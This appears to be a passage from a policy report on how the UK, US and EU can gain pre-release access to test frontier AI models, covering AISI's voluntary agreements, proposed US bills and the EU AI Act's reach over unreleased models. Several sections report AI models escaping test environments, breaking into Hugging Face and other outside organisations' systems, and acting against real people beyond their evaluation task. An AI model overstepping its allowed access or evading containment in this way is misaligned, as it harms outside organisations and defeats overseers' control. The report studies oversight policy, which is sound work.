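A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A model that succeeds in three of only ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" might be luck. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is more informative, because no model had managed it before.

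Hacking is also easier in the simulations than it usually is, because there are no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. It published this finding, which is useful for a hospital or a local council, with advice on basic security.

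That August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI deserves credit for reporting the incident, but a developer now has a fair reason to ask how AISI will contain a dangerous model before sharing one.

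### Why developers let AISI in

AISI's technical skill is probably the main reason companies let it test their models without a legal requirement. It has measured hacking ability since 2023, so it can compare a new model with those from the past three years, which few outsiders can do. It has also hired well despite paying less than the private sector, and evaluators in other countries, including the United States, use its testing software, Inspect. A company that lets AISI test a model is likely to learn something from it, as Anthropic did before it redesigned its filters.

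Developers also gain credible outside support for their claims. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as exceptionally powerful, so sceptics could dismiss the claim as marketing. Within a week of the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's results supported it. The prospect of such support gives a company a reason to disclose a model when it wants to publicise the model's capabilities, but a weaker one when testing is likely to show that the safeguards don't work.

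Thorough tests are expensive. Ten full attempts at "The Last Ones" can use a billion tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit. A tester with less money would have stopped sooner and concluded that the model was less dangerous than it is. Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

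AISI is also part of the government, and the NCSC, its partner on cyber defence, belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ. As in the United States, staff with security clearances can draw on secret knowledge that developers lack. Outsiders can't easily judge how much developers value this, since any results would be secret too.

Ties with CAISI should also help the UK secure testing agreements. In 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, and they renewed the partnership in a later memorandum on technology. Joint testing saves a developer from explaining the same model twice. It also reassures a US company that its own government approves of the arrangement, which is valuable as long as that approval lasts.

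Finally, AISI cannot fine anyone, so developers have the same reason to be candid with it as with CAISI. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* stated that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. These explanations could all be true, and no developer has publicly ranked its reasons.

### When consent ran out

The arrangement is weak because a developer can decline testing or choose a date that leaves AISI little time to test the model.

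| Date | Model | What AISI got |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 | No access before release |
| Late 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Tests before release, jointly with the US institute |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Early access, with results public within a week of the announcement |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access before release |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Tests in the week of release |
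| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | White House reportedly asked the companies to wait for US tests |

Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic did not submit to AISI during this period of cooperation. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it while giving similar American organisations access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

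Two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, OpenAI released Astra, which it rated as having "critical" hacking ability. AISI did test Astra, so the two companies treated AISI differently. But AISI's pause on its riskiest cyber evaluations was still in force, so its work on Astra probably left out the tests that mattered most.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior official wanted American systems secured before partners saw the models, and explained the request by saying "they're American companies". The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the White House had either not applied it strictly before or finished its earlier reviews soon enough that Britain did not notice a delay.

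Politico's report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies these as the models affected. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can test it as any customer would, though with the model's refusals switched on. AISI could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not selling it in Britain.

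The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report summarised in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time since Politico's story, but the wait for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted 40 days. The reversal allowed American developers to share models early, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported, but did not oblige them to. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again. If AISI had lost access to DeepMind's models too, DeepMind's written promise of priority had protected AISI no better than Anthropic's silence on the subject.

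Supporters of the British approach can reply that AISI has still seen models earlier than bodies with legal powers. Their best example is Mythos Preview. AISI had published its findings on the model by mid-April, while the EU, which also wanted to see it, had no power to demand access until August. The example is a poor test of the argument because the EU's powers had not yet started and AISI had begun building its laboratory much earlier.

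Legal powers can also secure access before launch, since China's internet regulator, the CAC, appears to test chatbots routinely before they are released. But it tests them as an ordinary user would and looks mainly for forbidden content. To test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, the UK's AISI has had earlier and deeper access through voluntary agreements than any regulator is known to have obtained by legal order.

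Mythos 5.1 shows how quickly that advantage can disappear. A British power to compel access would need legislation, and it might not have secured the model either, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations and had to consider the US government's wishes. But it would at least have given Narayan something besides goodwill to bargain with.

If developers or the US government block access to closed models again, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can still download open-weight models without permission. In 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing such models would eventually give AISI a rough idea of what the closed models it couldn't test were capable of, but by then criminals could download the open-weight models too.

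## Proposals to turn voluntary testing into a legal duty

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required American developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The 2023 reporting order

Biden's executive order relied on the government's power to demand information from industry under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting presidents direct factories towards defence needs. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to describe the training to the Commerce Department and explain how it kept intruders out. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model had done in red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

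Officials would have learned from these reports that a powerful model was coming months before its launch, but the reports would not have given them access to test it. If a company's own tests had missed the model's ability to hack, its report to the government would have left that out too.

The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. That September, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. Critics had argued that Congress wrote the Act to get weapons and supplies made, not to supervise software companies. No court ruled on this objection before Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports. A lasting duty would therefore need a statute.

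### What three states compel

States acted first. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three as enacted.

| Law | Documents | Incident reports | Outside audit | The model itself |
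|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and a report on each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | No |

California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials may therefore learn of a danger before the public can use the model, but they must rely on the developer's assessment because they have no right to test the model themselves. Illinois improves on this by adding an outside auditor to examine the company, though the state itself does not inspect it.

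FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California and New York definitions of a reportable incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if no such harm resulted.

The fines are modest for companies of this size. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the state caps at $1 million to $3 million. California may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November 2026 the state announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

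### Why supporters want a federal duty

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, pointed to the summer's incidents in arguing for a federal law. She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

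Groups ranging from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They accepted that voluntary agreements have made AI development more visible, but objected that these agreements reach only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for examination of models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.

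Senator Adam Schiff of California makes a different argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026). He welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law requiring every company to accept them. This is the more persuasive argument because it holds even if every company that has signed an agreement keeps its word. A developer that spends a month letting outsiders attack its model loses a month to a rival that doesn't, whereas a legal duty would delay both equally.

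### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give officials access to more of a model than any other bill would. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which has long experience protecting dangerous secrets because it oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

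The developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the programme. On request, it would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, and the bill's examples include the underlying code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas most penalties in this field set a maximum rather than a minimum.

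The bill requires developers to take part in testing but doesn't require their models to pass. A company that had sent the department everything it asked for could release a model even if the tests showed it could break into a power grid, and officials would need some other law to stop the release.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It came from the 269-page draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, and took seven weeks to go from draft to introduction, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

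The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the deepest access to private organisations. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The bill defines the largest developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers in a lower tier, with at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

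If a verifier suspected that a new model was better at hacking than its developer admitted, it could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to "systems". The developer would have to provide whatever was reasonably necessary for the assessment. The bill doesn't mention models with reduced safeguards, but a verifier could make a good case that it needed one. The developer could set security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets, and the verifier's report would have to describe any serious limit on its work. A developer that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day.

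Officials would get a report on this work at least every six months, could request the unredacted version with its supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment at any time. "Supporting materials" would presumably cover test transcripts, but reading the phrase to include the model would be a stretch. An official who distrusted the verifier would therefore have to order another assessment instead of running the test themselves.

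The bill's strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and wilful violations would be crimes.

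Two details of the July text could badly weaken the bill. First, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Second, the bill would take effect slowly, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers could then wait up to a year after the first licence before hiring a verifier.

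Trahan released a revised version of the July bill in November. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revision instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. It still relies on private verifiers, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

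### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers must for a new drug, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let developers launch unless the government intervened. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would again do the testing, and the government would rely on their evidence to make its decision.

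The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, whether to the public or only to their own staff. Jacobs drafted it with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and they published a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintentional harm their models caused to outsiders.

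This bill would let CAISI, which now tests models by consent, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. Hashim and colleagues think the agency could then ban fully automated AI research. They say the bill's biggest weakness is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Only the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

| Bill | Who examines the model | Power over its release | Status in early December 2026 |
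|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Developers that do not take part may not deploy | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders | Introduced in July, revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government may block a model | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |

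The most important difference between these bills is whether officials or private firms do the testing. Private firms can pay engineers market salaries, and several could work at once. But the developer would hire and pay the verifier, which would have an interest in keeping the client. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from nothing. For so few companies, the government seems the better choice, provided that Congress protects its testers from political pressure. Evaluators who reported to the Commerce Secretary might find it hard to fail a model that the White House wanted released.

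### What opponents say

Opponents of a legal duty worry most about slowing American companies down. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government was so concerned about chilling AI development that it actively opposed state rules. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers are partly meant to answer the complaint about cost, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years can afford an assessor. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the July version, said the bill targets only the handful of companies building the most advanced systems, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

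Delay is a more serious problem, especially under a licensing system like Schiff's. If the testers could handle two models a month and companies finished five, the queue would grow by three each month, and officials would have to choose between holding up safe products and approving models they had hardly examined. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that mandatory testing is effective only if CAISI has enough people and tools to keep pace with releases. Congress could reduce delays by funding the testers before the duty starts.

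Companies also have reason to fear that their secrets will leak. Criminals used a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain, and a model with reduced safeguards could be more useful to them. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting a developer require its yearly auditor to work on the premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. These restrictions would make leaks less likely, but they would also recreate part of the problem that followed the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI controlled what its visitors could take away. The narrower limits that the bill lets developers place on verifiers are a better compromise.

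The constitutional objections depend on what the law requires. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A duty to publish a safety framework could be challenged on similar grounds, although the government can more easily compel companies to disclose facts about a product's dangers than opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to report confidentially to a regulator should be even easier to defend.

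Inspections raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to object before a neutral judge when police demand their guest registers. It recognised only four industries, not including AI, as so closely regulated that inspectors need less permission: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Placing evaluators permanently in a company's offices, as the SAFE AI Act would, would be easier to defend in court if the law gave the company a quick way to contest a demand.

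Finally, a company could claim that officials who take its trade secrets have taken its property and must pay for it. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned pesticide data. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed secrets it had promised to protect, but not if the company had submitted them knowing that disclosure was possible. Clear rules and strict confidentiality would therefore answer much of this objection. None of these cases suggests that Congress can't compel access to a model, though they give a developer several ways to delay it.

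### Prospects after the midterms

Every bill before the current Congress lapses when it ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which will be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

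Those majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House and to control what reaches the Senate floor. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A veto is a real possibility. The three newest proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but the White House told Congress in its spring 2026 policy framework not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Trump also expressly avoided mandatory licensing in his June order on AI and cybersecurity.

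The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of becoming law in some form. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and three of the six representatives who introduced the July version were Republicans. But that version also overrode state laws, as many Republicans wanted. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, had written in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the same feature of the Great American AI Act was harmful enough to outweigh the rest of the bill. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, and the most likely bargain is some limit on state laws in return for his support.

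The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and its drafters are still seeking comments, so an early vote is unlikely. Schiff's licensing system would be harder to pass, since it has no Republican support so far and would place the heaviest demands on the agency running it. Hawley and Blumenthal have the advantage of belonging to different parties, and in September 2026 they were pressing leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

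Democrats also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the party to fracture because it won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair in January. In October she published a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

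### Britain's missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Labour won, and the new government repeated the idea in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, but didn't name a bill. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Security Institute independence from ministers.

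Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had done so partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Britain still has no such law. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by the advocacy group Control AI for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

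Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025 without waiting for the government to legislate. It would require any business that develops or uses AI to let accredited outsiders audit its systems. This would give the auditors real access, but the duty would apply to a small shop with a chatbot as well as to Google DeepMind. Bills like his also rarely become law without the government's support.

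The government's narrower plan is more sensible. However, simply making the published memoranda binding would achieve little, because they leave out nearly all the terms of access. A useful British bill would have to set those terms itself.

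## Do the powers reach models that have not been released?

The EU and China tie the start of the duty to disclose mainly to a model's launch, and by then its developer may have been using it for months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). In May 2026, METR estimated the average gap between the best internal and best public models at about two months.

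A model can also be more dangerous inside the company than after its release. Customers get it with filters and few permissions, whereas engineers who want help building the next model may let it read company code and run experiments on company computers. Pistillo adds that such a model may need information about the developer's safety and security mechanisms, which would have to stop it if it misbehaved.

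There is a reasonable case for exempting unreleased models. Developers train many experimental models and discard most of them, so a duty to document each one would overwhelm both the researchers and a regulator that has fewer than 100 specialists. The argument that a model on a closed server cannot harm anyone outside the company has been much less convincing since the summer of 2026, when models under test got into other organisations' systems.

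### What the EU definitions leave out

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's new powers allow the Commission to evaluate models before release, but the Act itself is much less clear on this point.

Suppose a Californian developer finishes a model in March. Its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use it to write code all summer, and the company releases it in September. Can the AI Office demand to see the model in June?

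The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The Act's duties fall on providers, and a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. This means first supplying it there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free.

In June this model has no customers, so in the ordinary sense of the words, the developer has not "placed it on the market" and is not yet its "provider". The AI Office therefore has nobody to send an order to. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary by 张颖 (2026), calls this a structural gap and says it arose because lawmakers were thinking of finished, static models.

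The Act's treatment of AI systems supports this narrow reading. The Act covers companies that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Since lawmakers wrote a rule about in-house use of systems, they evidently could have written one for models too.

Even on the narrow reading, the Office would know something before September. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk. Signatories of the code of practice also promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before launch, and to continue developing it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Model Report they submit at launch must describe how they have used the model so far, including any use in developing or testing other models.

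The Office would therefore find out in September what the engineers had been doing in June. But these duties concern models being brought to market. If the developer never meant to sell the model, it could argue that none of them applied.

### The case for covering in-house models

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Andrš considers this especially important for AI that creates new versions of itself, since companies often do that work entirely in-house.

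Pistillo works through the text in detail and finds two routes to the same conclusion.

One way to cover an unreleased model is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation uses a similar phrase to cover use in a trader's own business. If commercial activity has the same meaning in the AI Act, the developer placed its model on the market when it gave the Dublin engineers access. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading, because they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

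This reading stretches the phrase "placing on the market" a long way, since it would not ordinarily cover a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo concedes that the natural meaning supports the opposite reading, and that the broad reading leaves very little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", although the Act uses both terms. The guidelines are also only the Commission's opinion, which a court could reject.

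The other route, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The engineers in Dublin use the model through a coding assistant with an interface, tools and permission to change files, and the European Commission accepts that an AI agent will typically be a system. A company can put a system into service for its own use, so the model inside would come under the Act along with the system.

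The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A firm that trained a small model to sort its own invoices could rely on this, but a frontier developer probably could not, because the recital (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes these models from the exception.

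However, a recital can explain a law but cannot change it, and Pistillo cites many EU judgments to this effect. If the Act's definition excludes research models, the word "always" in a recital cannot include them. Recital 97 itself also excludes models that a developer uses before launch solely for research, development and prototyping, so both sides can quote it.

Pistillo also points to an odd result of the narrow reading. The Act would cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but exempt one built on the company's most capable model. That is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers intended the narrow reading, but it is not proof, because they may have given model developers lighter duties in general.

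### When in-house use counts as research

The article excludes models used for research before launch, while the recital excludes only those used *solely* for research. If the engineers in Dublin used the model to write billing software, the developer could not rely on the recital's exclusion, but it could argue that some research was enough to meet the article's.

Using a model to design its successor is a harder case because the research leads to a product. Article 2(6) of the Act separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for "scientific research and development", but the Act does not define that phrase. Recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research and adds that other systems a company uses for research remain under the Act.

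To distinguish scientific research from product development, Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, work counts as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product development. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how models deceive people would be scientific research, and using a model to speed up the training of the next commercial one would be product development.

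The analogy is useful but inconclusive. Size is a poor test of whether work is pure science because, as Pistillo acknowledges, some pure science projects are very large, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Purpose is not a much better test, since a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product.

Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when the company starts using the model in its daily work, even if only its own staff use it.

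The most sensible place to draw the line seems to be between internal use and testing. Andrš's conclusion is fairly strong for a systemic-risk model that employees in the EU already rely on, but much weaker for one that is still in a test environment. This is a problem for the Commission because the incidents that made the question urgent happened in tests.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that only the company could use. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

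Soares reported that Google disclosed another incident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. In October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel about similar incidents involving Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

张颖 reports that outside experts found OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May, about two months before the break-in, and had let the training continue. This helps the case for earlier access. Nobody outside the company had a right to ask for an explanation, though an inspector with access in May might have missed the signs or accepted the company's explanation.

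OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The Office later sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still being tested, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian account of the Euronews story.

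A Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The definitions give the official's answer only weak support, because they depend on whether a model is supplied, not on its impact. OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission might have a stronger argument under the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test anything on Hugging Face.

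If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, it also gives officials no right to examine the model's containment until that containment has failed.

The lawyers' position has a different weakness. It depends on what counts as a test, and the developer decides what to call one. A company could describe a model as "under test" for a year while half its staff used it every day. If the label alone were enough, any developer could avoid the Act by never declaring its tests finished.

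The AI Office may not need to settle this question for now. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so they are providers whatever a court decides about the escaped models. Under Article 91, the Office can request information it needs to check a provider's compliance, and how a company contains its experiments is plausibly relevant to whether it protects the models it sells. Neither company could easily refuse such a request just because the model in the incident was not on sale.

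To order access to the internal research model itself under Article 92, the Commission would have to show that the Act covers that particular model. Officials may therefore have a strong claim to information about an unreleased model but only a weak claim to test it.

Incident reports could face the same difficulty. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but warn that it may not cover future ones. The Act might not cover, for example, a break-in by a model that its developer had no plans to sell.

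### The dispute over Mythos

A milder form of this question had already come up in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The Commission also wanted access to the model, but its powers had not yet taken effect, so it could only request it.

OpenAI offered the European Commission direct access to its newest model, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was the first company to do so. Anthropic had met EU officials at least four times by then. Regnier called those exchanges constructive but said they had not reached the stage of shared access, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*.

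The Commission sought access to the model for months and reached an agreement only in June, Stan reported. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

ENISA helps European governments and companies defend their networks, but it does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. It could use Mythos to look for flaws in European software, as Anthropic's other partners were doing. The AI Office, however, would have wanted to know whether Anthropic had properly assessed the model's risks and could control them. Giving ENISA access would not settle that unless ENISA ran the right tests and shared the results with the AI Office.

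The terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether ENISA was to get an ordinary account or a version with fewer safeguards, or how long it could keep using the model. ENISA does not seem to have published any findings from Mythos either, so it is unclear whether it ever used the access. This is a poor result after several months of negotiation over a model that worried European officials so much.

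Even if the Commission's powers had started sooner, its access to Mythos in April would have depended on whether any of Anthropic's partners were in the EU. Under the Act, a model can be placed on the market without a public launch, and supplying it to a single company in the EU, even free of charge, could count. If Anthropic had supplied Mythos to at least one organisation there, the AI Office would have had a good claim to access. If every partner was outside the EU, the Commission would have had to rely on arguments about in-house use.

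A developer can stay outside the EU's reach by not offering a model there, whatever its reasons. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so neither European customers nor AISI had access to it. The Act's duties for that model had probably not begun, although anyone who stole it could have used it against a European hospital as easily as an American one.

### Developers outside the EU

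The European Commission explains that the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. The Office can send its questions to the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. Developers of free, open-source models do not need a representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

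The requirement to appoint a representative spares officials in Brussels from having to pursue a company that might have no office or staff in Europe. It helps much less with unreleased models, because a developer needs a representative only when it is about to enter the EU market, and the representative holds documents about the model but not the model itself.

A company that uses a system in-house puts it into service only if that use is "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret this. Use by engineers in Dublin would probably be enough. If only a San Francisco office used the model, the Commission would need another argument.

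The Act may supply one, because it also covers AI systems abroad whose output somebody uses in the EU. Pistillo thinks the system could fall under the Act if, for example, the model in San Francisco works out a better way to train its successor and the company sends the method to Dublin. But the provision mentions only systems, so the Commission would have to rely on recital 97 again to reach the model inside.

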